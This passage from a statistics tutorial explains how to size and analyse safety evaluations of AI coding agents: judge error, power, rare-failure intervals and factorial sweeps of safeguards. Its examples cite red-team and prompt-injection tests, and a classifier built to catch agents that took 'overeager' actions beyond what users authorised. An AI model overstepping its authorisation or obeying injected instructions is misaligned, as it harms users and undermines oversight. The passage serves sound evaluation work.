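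An evaluator can test the whole procedure by comparing two samples from the same model configuration, where the true difference is zero. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this for 40 configurations. On questions about self-interested behaviour, the 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which matches the 5% expected by chance. Kaplan asked every question in six wordings and resampled whole questions, because answers to different wordings of the same question are not independent. The company can run the same check by comparing two of its four baseline repeats with the other two.

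### Errors by the judge

If the judge misses a share m of unsafe runs and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, a true rate p appears as

observed rate = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p).

Suppose the company's judge misses 10% of unsafe runs and flags 2% of safe ones. A configuration with a true rate of 2.3% would then have a measured rate of 4% and fail the company's limit. With a judge that misses 30% of unsafe runs and flags no safe ones, a true rate of 5.6% would be measured as 3.9%, and the configuration would pass. More runs don't reduce this error, because it is the same in every batch. Comparisons between configurations are less affected. If the judge has the same miss rate m and false-alarm rate f in both, it only shrinks the true difference, multiplying it by 1 − m − f. But a checking model adds many blocked attempts to the logs, so a judge that mistakes them for executed actions would make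 more errors when the checking model is on.

Measuring m is hard when unsafe runs are rare. The judge flagged 19 of the pilot's 320 runs. If people check 100 of the other 301 and find no unsafe runs, there could still be as many as seven among the remaining 201. It is therefore worth reading all 320 logs, even though this is tedious.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger errors. The benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards produce harmful answers. Measured against human labels, its panel of judge models missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those error rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, because the panel would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses, and the reported unsafe rate under attack was only 18.65%. The labelled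 responses must have been harder to judge than the typical one. Judge error may differ from one set of logs to another, so the company should measure it on logs from its own pilot.

The human labels have limits too. Nine reviewers labelled 40 of the responses independently, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict, and a single person labelled the other 819.

Maple and colleagues treat their whole release as a pilot for sizing the next one. The human labels appeared to vary more with the model that wrote the response than with the person who judged it, so the next release will draw labelled examples from more models. The benchmark's smallest sample was the 24 unmodified prompts for each type of hazard, which makes it the easiest to enlarge. The company's pilot has the same purpose on a smaller scale.

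### How much depends on the choice of judge and prompt

Using a single judge hides another source of error, since a different judge might give different verdicts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) calls the combined effect of such choices *total evaluation error*. The method is to vary judges, prompt wordings, temperatures and repeats together in a pilot, estimate the variance from each, and project how much a new design would reduce that variance.

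One application used 141 responses from AILuminate, an MLCommons safety benchmark. Differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions. Wording by itself and repeated scoring each contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings halved the standard error at nine times the cost. The full set of combinations cost 120 times as much and reduced the standard error by only another 5%.

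In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the corrected ones were about two to three times as large. Several agent benchmarks report intervals that count only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, which leaves out even more of the noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work in a command line, the published intervals do not overlap for 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

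Messing compared different judges, while Kaplan measured how consistently one judge scored the same replies. Kaplan's judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and when it scored 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. These results don't contradict Messing's, because a judge can give the same labels every time and still be too lenient.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) show in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* that average accuracy can hide differences in the kinds of errors judges make. They had ten models judge whether answers to 600 hard questions were correct. The models were right 96.5% of the time on average, and changing the judge's design rarely affected accuracy. But the share of a judge's errors that came from accepting a wrong answer differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models. Two safety judges with equal accuracy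 could likewise differ in whether they mostly miss unsafe actions or mostly flag safe ones.

The right standard error depends on the claim. If the company asks only whether the checking model lowers the rate under one particular judge, other judges don't matter, and Messing acknowledges that the wider interval is then too cautious. But the 4% limit applies to the actual rate of unsafe actions, so to test against it the company should score the pilot with two or three judges from different developers and compare each judge's scores with the human labels.

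### Mixed-effects models

The variance formulas above become awkward when tasks have unequal numbers of runs or several settings change at once. A *mixed-effects model* handles all of this in one equation. For the pilot it could be

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x + uₜ + vₜx,

where p is the chance that a run of task t is unsafe, and x is 1 with the checking model on and 0 without it. The left side is the *log-odds*, a scale that keeps p between 0 and 1. On it, 8% is −2.44 and 4% is −3.18. The *fixed effects* β₀ and β₁ are the baseline level and the checking model's effect on a typical task. The *random effects* uₜ and vₜ are the task's own departures from them, and the model usually assumes that each follows a bell curve. The variance of u describes differences in risk between tasks, and the variance of v describes the task-by-setting part.

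Keller and colleagues fitted statistical models of this family to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. This gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required stronger assumptions. The fitted models also reveal differences that averages hide. NIST reports that the language models scored about 83% both on questions about small tables and on questions about logical fallacies, but their answers to a given question varied less between attempts for the table questions.

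A bell curve describes the company's pilot poorly, because 33 of 40 tasks had no unsafe runs. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a similar pattern on GAIA. With ten repeats per task, agents mostly succeeded every time or failed every time. The researchers therefore let each task's success rate vary around the statistical model's prediction according to a beta distribution, which can concentrate near 0 and 1. This version fitted the data better than the ordinary one.

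### Partial pooling and the price of priors

HiBayES is *hierarchical*, meaning that it treats tasks, or groups of tasks, as members of a larger population and estimates them together. The result is *partial pooling*, in which each estimate moves towards the group average, and moves further when it has fewer runs behind it. A simple version gives a task's own rate the weight

between-task variance/(between-task variance + within-task variance/T),

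which is 0.70 in the baseline pilot. A task with two unsafe runs out of four then gets an estimated rate of 37% instead of 50%. A task with none gets 2.5% instead of zero, which is sensible after only four runs. With 40 repeats the weight would rise to 0.96, and pooling would hardly matter.

HiBayES is also *Bayesian*, so it needs a *prior*, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. A mild prior has little influence when there are thousands of runs, but it can determine the result when there are few. Priors designed for measuring accuracy can be badly wrong for rare harms. In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that puts an overall success rate between roughly 10% and 90%. An unsafe-action rate of 8% is outside that range, and a rate of 1% is far outside it.

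Their priors also assume that groups within the same level differ by only about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, which is less than one percentage point when the rate is around 8%. If the company used the same priors for its two configurations, the model would shrink the pilot's 4.4-point reduction to less than half a point, and a real halving of the unsafe-action rate would look like no effect.

Luettgau and colleagues also propose calling two models equivalent when one interval lies entirely inside the other. This rule again mistakes a lack of evidence for equality. With a flat prior, 1 unsafe run in 10 and 4 in 40 would count as equivalent, although the 10 runs are compatible with an unsafe rate above 35%. A Bayesian analysis can instead judge equivalence by the margin in the company's plan.

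A *prior predictive check* is more useful here. The evaluator simulates results from the prior alone and checks whether they are believable. If most simulated sweeps show unsafe-action rates near 50%, the prior is wrong for this agent. The company should also fit the model again under a second reasonable prior. If the conclusion changes, the company needs more runs before relying on either answer.

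## How many tasks and repeats a comparison needs

The number of runs needed depends mostly on the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect, because detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Suppose the invented company would pay for the checking model if the model lowered the unsafe-action rate from 8% to 5%.

### From a difference to a number of runs

A difference is significant at the 0.05 threshold if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, luck would put the observed difference below the threshold half the time, so the power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true difference δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

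δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE.

With n independent runs of each configuration and true rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error is √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n). Solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/δ².

Distinguishing 8% from 5% takes 7.84 × (0.0736 + 0.0475)/0.03² ≈ 1,055 runs of each configuration, so a single comparison would use two thirds of the budget. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 runs of each. Raising the power to 90% increases the 1,055 runs to about 1,410. In Bjarnason and colleagues' table for coding agents, detecting a 2-point gain takes nine passes, but 20 if the significance threshold is 0.001.

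Comparing two single configurations with 200 runs each gives only about a 23% chance of detecting the difference between 8% and 5%. The full sweep uses each run to help estimate the effects of all five settings. Half of the 32 configurations have the checking model on and half have it off, with the other four settings balanced between the halves. The company can therefore compare 1,600 runs with 1,600, which raises that chance to 93%.

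That figure is optimistic. The pilot has already used 320 runs, which lowers the power to about 91%, and the final check will need runs too. More importantly, 8% is the rate with every setting at its looser level. In the sweep, each setting is at its stricter level in half the runs, so the average rates will probably be lower. If the checking model reduces the average rate by the same proportion, from 4% to 2.5%, even 1,600 runs a side give only 67% power.

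### What shared tasks save

The formula above assumes that each configuration gets its own tasks. Miller applies standard methods of experiment design to language model evaluations to work out how many tasks a paired comparison needs. With T repeats per task in each configuration, the number of tasks is

n = 2.8² × (ω² + (σ²_A + σ²_B)/T)/δ²,

where ω² is the task-by-setting variance and σ²_A and σ²_B are the within-task variances of the two configurations. In the pilot, ω² was about 0.005 and the other two summed to 0.069. Detecting a 3-point reduction with one run per task then takes about 640 tasks, a third fewer than if the configurations had separate tasks.

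Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed by more when the two configurations tend to fail on the same tasks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains one case where pairing hardly reduces the number and one where it reduces it a lot. In the first, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937, including 800 that the testers missed, but let through 6 that the testers caught.

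*McNemar's test*, the standard paired test for yes-or-no outcomes, uses only such disagreements. If the two reviewers were equally good, the 806 disagreements would split about evenly. They split too unevenly for the classifier's advantage of 75 percentage points to be luck. Pairing barely reduced the standard error, from 1.43 points to 1.37, because the testers' catches were almost unrelated to the classifier's. Both caught the same 137 commands, and about 127 would be expected by chance.

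In the second case, the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier before and after Anthropic improved it, using attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of these attacks, which was its average across all of Apollo's attacks, the two versions disagreed on about 8% of them. Detecting this improvement with 80% power takes about 330 attacks if both versions are tested on the same attacks, or about 770 per version if each is tested on different ones.

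*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that makes these tests easy to run. It takes a table with one row per task and model and computes paired tests, confidence intervals and power. For yes-or-no results with fewer than 25 disagreements, it uses an exact version of McNemar's test. Chandrahas compared nine models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions, but had to use unpaired tests because evaluators had published only total scores, not results for each question. After a correction for the 36 comparisons among the nine models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including one of 1.3 points. Paired tests might have found some of these gaps significant.

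### More tasks or more repeats

The company has only 200 tasks rather than 640, but by Miller's formula it could make up the difference with four repeats per task in each configuration, or 1,600 runs in total. However, the pilot measured the task-by-setting variance very imprecisely. If the true variance is one standard error higher, at 0.018, the company needs 14 repeats, or 5,600 runs. Even if the variance is 0.005, no number of repeats on 200 tasks gives 80% power to detect a reduction below 1.4 points in the wider population of tasks.

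New tasks help more than repeats, if we ignore the work of creating them. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions. Going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Spreading each model's 1,980 answers over 1,980 different questions would lower it to about 4.2.

In practice, someone has to write each task and check that its scoring works. The cheapest number of repeats for a given precision is

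T = √((cost of a new task × (σ²_A + σ²_B))/(cost of one run in each configuration × ω²)).

At the earlier hypothetical price of $4.80 a run, one run in each configuration costs $9.60. The company should run each task about four times in each configuration if a new task also costs $9.60, and about 12 times if a new task costs $96.

Running every task just once can produce an accurate average, but it doesn't show whether a second run would have given the same result. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* and propose running every task once, then repeating a random subset. With 880 programming tasks and a budget of 1,100 outputs, for example, 220 tasks get a second run. When the researchers applied this design to recorded results, the 95% intervals in 15 of 16 model configurations were narrower on average than those from drawing 1,100 outputs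 at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

The method should suit safety sweeps, because the interval narrows when repeats of the same task agree, and most tasks never produce an unsafe run. But these intervals only cover the average over a planned set of runs on those 880 tasks, not the wider population of tasks.

An evaluator short of money might also run only some of the tasks. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results to find how many tasks it takes to reproduce the full benchmark's verdict on which of two agents is better. A share of the tasks counted as sufficient if it kept each kind of wrong verdict to 5% or less, represented every group of tasks, and left at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, needed 15% of its tasks, while SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. For SWE-bench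 Lite, a smaller version, even 95% was not sufficient, but 75% was when each group was allowed to be one task short. The share needed on one benchmark is therefore not a safe guide for another. Agreeing with the full benchmark is also a lower standard than identifying the better agent, because the full benchmark's verdict may be wrong.

### Why interactions need so many more runs

The company may also want to know whether the checking model helps less when the safety instructions are present. This is an interaction, and Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* why interactions are much harder to detect than main effects.

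Suppose the sweep has N runs, and a single run has variance σ². The checking model's main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 runs each, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction is the checking model's effect without the instructions minus its effect with them. That calculation uses four averages of N/4 runs each, so the standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

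or twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Making up a factor of 4 takes 4² = 16 times the runs. (Some textbooks define the interaction as half this difference. That halves its standard error too, so the number of runs stays the same.)

For example, suppose the checking model lowers the unsafe-action rate by 3.75 points without the instructions and by 2.25 points with them. Its main effect is the average of the two, 3 points, and the interaction is the difference, 1.5 points. With all 3,200 runs, the company has 93% power to detect the main effect but only 14% to detect the interaction. Reaching 80% power for the interaction would take about 34,000 runs.

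The factor of 16 applies when the interaction is half the size of the main effect. An interaction as large as the main effect needs four times the runs, and one twice as large needs no extra runs. An interaction twice the main effect is plausible for safety settings because one safeguard can make another redundant. If the checking model lowers the rate by 6 points without the instructions and by nothing with them, the main effect is the average, 3 points, and the interaction is the difference, 6 points. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* likewise bases its sample sizes on the shape of the interaction, distinguishing effects that weaken, disappear or reverse. The company should therefore name the few interactions it expects to be large and accept that it will learn little about the others.

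### When failures are rare

The usual interval, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, is unreliable when unsafe runs are rare. If none of 200 runs is unsafe, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 0%, as if the agent could never act unsafely. If one is unsafe, the interval runs from −0.5% to 1.5%. When the true rate is 1%, intervals from 200 runs contain it only about 86% of the time, not the intended 95%. Nearly all the misses occur when no run is unsafe, which is the result most likely to reassure an evaluator.

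The *exact binomial interval*, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids this by working directly with the probabilities of the counts. After k unsafe runs in n, its upper limit is the underlying rate at which k or fewer unsafe runs would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. For one unsafe run in 200, the interval is 0.01% to 2.8%. It is often wider than necessary, but when judging whether an agent is safe, it is better to overstate the uncertainty than to understate it.

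With no unsafe runs, the calculation fits on one line. An agent with an unsafe-action rate of p gets through n independent runs without an unsafe action with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

which is known as the *rule of three*. No unsafe actions in 200 runs therefore leaves rates up to about 1.5% open. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without an unsafe action, nearly the company's whole budget.

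The rule of three gives a one-sided limit. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, so the 3 becomes about 3.7. *CertClaim* (2026), which compares ways of checking whether a coding-agent service uses the model it advertises, reports two-sided intervals. One method raised no false alarms on 42 honest services, but the interval for its false-alarm rate reaches 8.4%. Another raised none on 84, and its interval reaches 4.3%. A small number of repeats leaves similar uncertainty. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* acknowledges that its twenty repeats show only that the reviewer changes its verdict less than about 16% of the time.

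### How often Claude Code's classifier makes mistakes

Anthropic first tested the classifier on 52 real overeager actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and reported that it missed 17% of them. That is about nine misses, with an exact 95% interval of roughly 8% to 30%. The false-alarm rate of 0.4% comes from 10,000 real tool calls, so its interval is only about 0.3% to 0.5%. Anthropic therefore had a much more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate than of the miss rate. Showing that a new version had reduced the miss rate from 17% to 10% would take about 370 real overeager actions per version, or fewer if both versions were tested on the same actions.

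Even the wide interval accounts only for random sampling error. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes actions that nobody noticed. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate.

The newer results come from larger samples, but the dangers in them are more artificial. The classifier missed 11% of the 1,053 planted commands, with an interval of about 9% to 13%. The improvements lowered the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the rate on real traffic.

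Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in content that the agent reads. Testers tried each one ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.4%. But repeated tries of the same attack tend to end the same way. If they always did, there would be only 72 independent results, and the limit would be about 4%. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, which probably made them less effective.

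A comparison can measure a safeguard's benefit only on tasks where something goes wrong without it. The test shows little about how much auto mode helps Claude, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks switched off. For GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Codex's automatic reviewer reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, a difference that would be significant even with only 72 independent results.

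### Planted hazards and risky tasks

An evaluator can make failures more common by planting hazards, such as a working credential in the project folder, or by running more of the naturally risky tasks. In the earlier scenario, the agent acts unsafely in 40% of runs on 40 of the company's 200 tasks and never on the rest. A checking model that halves the risk lowers the overall rate from 8% to 4%, and detecting that drop takes about 550 runs of each configuration. On the risky tasks alone, the rate falls from 40% to 20%, and detecting that drop takes about 80 runs of each.

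Risky tasks make up only a fifth of the company's work, so to get its overall rate of unsafe actions, it has to multiply the rate in each group by that group's share of real tasks and add the results. It therefore also needs some runs on the ordinary tasks. If 100 of these runs produce no unsafe actions, the rate on ordinary tasks could still be as high as 3%, which would add 2.4 percentage points to the overall rate, more than half of the company's 4% limit.

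Weighting also makes some results count much more than others. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of security rules written for Claude Code, checked an automatic classifier against human labels. The researchers labelled 60 items from each of three groups of very different sizes, so each label stood for about 63 items in the largest group but only 2.4 in the smallest. The classifier found an estimated 67% of the relevant items, with a 95% interval from 52% to 87%. A few missed items in the largest group could change that estimate a lot.

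The company should identify risky tasks by their content, such as access to credentials, rather than by whether they produced an unsafe run in the pilot. Some tasks produced an unsafe run by chance, and their rates of unsafe runs would fall on a second attempt even if no setting changed.

Planted hazards don't occur at a natural frequency, so no weight can convert the failure rate on them into a deployment rate. They can also differ from real hazards in difficulty. In its first tests, Claude Code's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out confidential data, but 17% of the real overeager actions. An evaluator with only the synthetic attempts would have estimated a miss rate about a third of that on the real actions. Planted hazards are most useful for comparing configurations, if the evaluator then checks the best one on ordinary tasks.

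### Why significant results from small experiments exaggerate

Low power hides real effects and also exaggerates the ones an experiment does find. With 200 runs on each side and true rates of 8% and 5%, the standard error is 2.5 points, so an observed difference must be at least 4.8 points to be significant. The true difference is only 3 points, so any significant reduction is an overestimate. On average, significant results would show a difference of about 6 points, twice the true difference. With 1,600 runs on each side, they would overstate it by only 4% on average.

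Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the *exaggeration ratio*. They also define a *Type S* error, a significant result with the wrong sign. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is 1.12 and wrong signs are almost impossible. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and wrong signs below about 10%. If the checking model lowered the rate only from 8% to 7.5%, a comparison of 200 runs with 200 would be significant about 5% of the time. Of those significant results, 29% would wrongly show the checking model making the agent less safe, and the average significant difference would be about 13 times too large.

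One of their examples is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, against 48% for the others. The difference was significant (p = 0.015), but earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference would be well under 1 percentage point. Even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result from a survey of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be about eight times too large on average.

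Gelman and Carlin therefore advise planning with an effect size from outside evidence, not from a small pilot. The company's pilot showed a reduction of 4.4 points. If the company planned for that reduction, it would choose about 450 runs of each configuration. But if the true reduction is 3 points, from 8% to 5%, the comparison would have only 45% power.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these calculations are less useful than their popularity suggests (Type M is another name for exaggeration). It recommends testing whether an effect exceeds a stated minimum, and reporting either an estimate corrected for the bias or the smallest observed effect that would have been significant. The smallest significant effect is easy to report because it requires no guess about the true effect. If readers know that a difference had to be at least 4.8 points to reach significance, they can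 see that a significant 5-point reduction may exaggerate the true effect.

### Runs needed at different base rates

The table gives the number of runs needed for 80% power at the 0.05 significance threshold, assuming independent runs on separate tasks. The last column applies to a single configuration and shows how many runs without an unsafe action would rule out the original rate with 95% confidence.

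| Original unsafe-action rate | Runs of each configuration to detect a halving | Runs of each configuration to detect a cut of a quarter | Runs without an unsafe action to rule out the original rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80 | 350 | 6 |
| 8% | 550 | 2,550 | 36 |
| 4% | 1,140 | 5,290 | 74 |
| 2% | 2,310 | 10,780 | 149 |
| 1% | 4,670 | 21,760 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 47,000 | 219,000 | 2,995 |

To detect a halving of any rate of 8% or below, each side of the comparison needs enough runs to produce about 45 unsafe ones at the original rate. The company has 2,880 runs left after its pilot. If it uses all of them to compare the two levels of each setting, each level gets 1,440. That is enough to detect a setting that halves a rate of 8% or 4%, but not one that cuts either rate by a quarter.

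## Testing settings together in a full factorial sweep

The company can compare 1,440 runs with 1,440 for all five settings only if it varies the settings together. A *full factorial* design runs every combination of levels. With k two-level settings, there are 2ᵏ combinations, so this is called a 2ᵏ design. Such a sweep can also show how the settings change each other's effects.

### Main effects and an interaction by hand

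Two of the company's settings are enough to show the arithmetic. The table codes the looser level of each setting as −1 and the stricter level as +1, which is called *effect coding*. The third column is the product of the first two.

| C: safety instructions | D: checking model | C × D | Unsafe-action rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 8% |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 5% |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 4% |
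| +1 | +1 | +1 | 3% |

The checking model changes the rate by 4 − 8 = −4 points without the instructions and by 3 − 5 = −2 points with them, so its main effect is the average, −3 points. The instructions change the rate by −3 points without the checking model and by −1 with it, so their main effect is −2 points. The interaction is the difference between the checking model's two effects, −2 − (−4) = +2 points. The positive sign means that the safeguards partly replace each other, because the instructions prevent some of the unsafe actions that the checking model would otherwise have stopped.

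The coded columns give the same results if you multiply each rate by the sign in a setting's column, add the four products and divide by two. For D this gives (−8 − 5 + 4 + 3)/2 = −3. The C × D column gives +1, which is half the interaction. The statistician Frank Yates defined the interaction as this halved value in the 1930s, and Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) explain his two reasons in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*. The halved value has the same standard error as a main effect, and adding it to D's main effect or subtracting it gives D's separate effects (−3 + 1 = −2 with the instructions, −3 − 1 = −4 without).

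A regression on the coded settings fits the equation

rate = 5 − 1 × C − 1.5 × D + 0.5 × C × D.

Each coefficient is half the corresponding effect, because moving from −1 to +1 is a change of two units. Many programs code the levels as 0 and 1 instead, and the coefficient for D then becomes −4, the effect with the instructions absent. In a worked example in *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* (Rocke, 2026), the temperature coefficient is 12 with 0/1 coding. But raising the temperature adds 12, 14, 31 or 35 to the outcome, depending on the other two settings, so the main effect is the average of these, 23. Readers can't tell which effect a coefficient measures unless the evaluator also reports the coding.

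Published sweeps don't always use these terms in the same way. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) varies the format, persona and urgency of prompts, and uses "main effect" to mean the change from the baseline when only one of these is changed. By that definition, the checking model's main effect in the table above would be −4, not −3. The paper then adds the three separate changes to the baseline and treats any gap between this sum and the result with all three combined as the three-way interaction. That gap also includes the interactions between each pair, so it can't show whether the problem comes from two of the constraints or from all three.

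Real safeguards can be much closer substitutes than those in the invented table. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards on 560 agent actions that ought to be blocked. Two model judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, about 1.1% of the actions would get past both, but 5.2% did. A set of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge, yet the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the prediction for independent errors. A company that already had one judge would therefore have gained more from adding the rules than from adding a second judge. No attacker was trying to evade the safeguards in these tests, and the rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions in a domain they weren't written for.

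### One setting at a time, or all together

The obvious alternative is to start from the baseline and change one setting at a time. That takes six configurations, with about 533 of the 3,200 runs each. If a setting lowers the unsafe-action rate from 8% to 5%, the standard error of its estimated effect is

√((0.0736 + 0.0475)/533) ≈ 1.5 percentage points.

For the factorial, the same calculation uses 1,600 runs on each side and gives a standard error of 0.9 points. With the 2,880 runs that remain after the pilot, the standard error is 1.6 points for one-at-a-time testing and 0.9 for the factorial. One-at-a-time testing would need three times as many runs to match the factorial, because each non-baseline run is used in only one comparison. Giving the baseline a larger share of the runs reduces the standard error, but it is still about 1.3 points with the full budget.

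Separate experiments, each with its own baseline, require an even larger total sample. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum*, a protocol for a trial of five components, reports that a factorial experiment would need 512 participants, while five individual experiments would need 2,560 in total.

Testing one setting at a time also gives no information about combinations. In the invented table, it would show separate reductions of 4 and 3 points, which suggest a rate of 1% with both safeguards, but the true rate is 3%. It can also lead to choosing a setting that helps only at the baseline. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to the design and training of a small language model. One of them, an attention gate, lowered the model's prediction error by 0.019 when added alone. Repeated runs varied by only about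 0.004, so the drop is unlikely to be luck. But the gate's average effect across 16 combinations of the five changes was almost zero (an increase of 0.002).

A reasonable objection to the factorial design is that the main effect may not be what the evaluator wants to know. Walwyn and colleagues describe a long disagreement about this among designers of clinical trials. In one tradition, dominant in British medicine since the 1970s, researchers use factorial trials to answer two questions at once. They want to know the effect of each treatment given alone, so they have to assume that the treatments don't interact. In the older tradition of Yates and Ronald Fisher, which began in agricultural research, researchers use factorials because treatments may interact. Fisher also argued that a result holds more widely if other conditions varied in the experiment. Walwyn and colleagues conclude that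 either use is sound if researchers state which effect they are estimating.

If the company intends to deploy the checking model without the safety instructions, it should use the 4-point reduction, not the 3-point average. A factorial can estimate the effect without the instructions from half the runs, with a standard error √2 times as large, or about 1.2 points. When safeguards do the same job, averaging also makes each one's effect smaller, which reduces the factorial's advantage. One-at-a-time testing is better at detecting a setting's effect only if the average effect is less than about 0.6 of the effect at the baseline, which could happen with five overlapping safeguards.

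Some averages are not worth computing because they combine settings or results that are not comparable. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) varied six factors, including the coding agent, and ran each of 144 configurations once. The researchers analysed the results separately within eight groups, because an effort level has meaning only within one agent and the tasks use different scales.

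### Percentages and log-odds

Whether two safeguards interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. In the table of invented rates, one safeguard alone reduces the rate from 8% to 4%, and the other alone reduces it to 5%. The next table keeps those three rates and varies the rate with both safeguards on.

| Rate with both safeguards on (invented) | Interaction in percentage points | Interaction in log-odds |
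|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −0.91 |
| 2% | +1 | −0.21 |
| 2.5% | +1.5 | +0.02 |
| 3% | +2 | +0.20 |

If the rate with both safeguards is 1%, the separate reductions of 4 and 3 points add up exactly, so there is no interaction in percentage points. On the log-odds scale, however, the safeguards strengthen each other, since the checking model cuts the rate by half without the instructions and by four fifths with them. If the combined rate is 2.5%, the checking model cuts the rate by half with or without the instructions, and the interaction on the log-odds scale almost vanishes. If it is 2%, the interaction has opposite signs on the two scales.

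*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* shows that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. Two settings that don't interact on one of these scales will therefore interact on the other. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines interaction separately for risk differences, risk ratios and odds ratios. A report of "no interaction" is incomplete unless it names the scale.

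Percentage points suit the company's decision, because the 4% limit and the number of harmful runs both relate directly to percentages. But adding the settings' effects in percentage points can predict impossible rates. If each of the five settings removed 2 points from a rate of 8%, the predicted rate with all five on would be −2%. A model fitted on the log-odds scale always predicts a rate between 0% and 100%. The company can fit its model on that scale, convert the predictions to percentages, and report the interactions in percentage points.

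The noise may matter more than the scale, because the 2-point interaction in the first table would have a standard error of about 1.5 points even with all 3,200 runs.

### The same tasks, spread over dates and model versions

Ideally, the company would test every configuration on the same tasks, but running all 200 tasks in all 32 configurations would take 6,400 runs. With 2,880 runs, it could run 90 tasks in every configuration, but more than half of its tasks would go unused.

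A better arrangement splits the configurations into two groups of 16, those with an even number of settings at the stricter level and those with an odd number. In each group, every setting is at each level eight times, and every pair of settings takes each of its four combinations four times. The company assigns 90 tasks at random to the even group and another 90 to the odd group. Each task runs in 16 configurations, half with the checking model on and half with it off, so the task's difficulty cancels when the company compares the two halves. A difference in difficulty between the two sets of tasks could bias only the estimate of the interaction of all five settings, which is hardly ever of interest. Given the variances from the pilot, the standard error for the checking model's effect on the wider population of tasks is about 0.9 points, against 1.0 when every configuration runs the same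 90 tasks.

Matched tasks can also make the estimate of an interaction more precise. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of safety in workplace agents, estimated whether the safety benefit of stating a required check explicitly depended on another feature of the task. The benefit was 0.3 points in one case and 2.3 in the other, each with a margin of error of just under 3 points. The interaction, which is the difference between these effects, was −2.0 points. Its margin of error would have been about 4 points if the two estimates had been independent, but the reported interval runs from −4.9 to +0.9, a margin of 2.9. An interaction of more than 5 points is therefore unlikely, but one of 2 or 3 points remains plausible.

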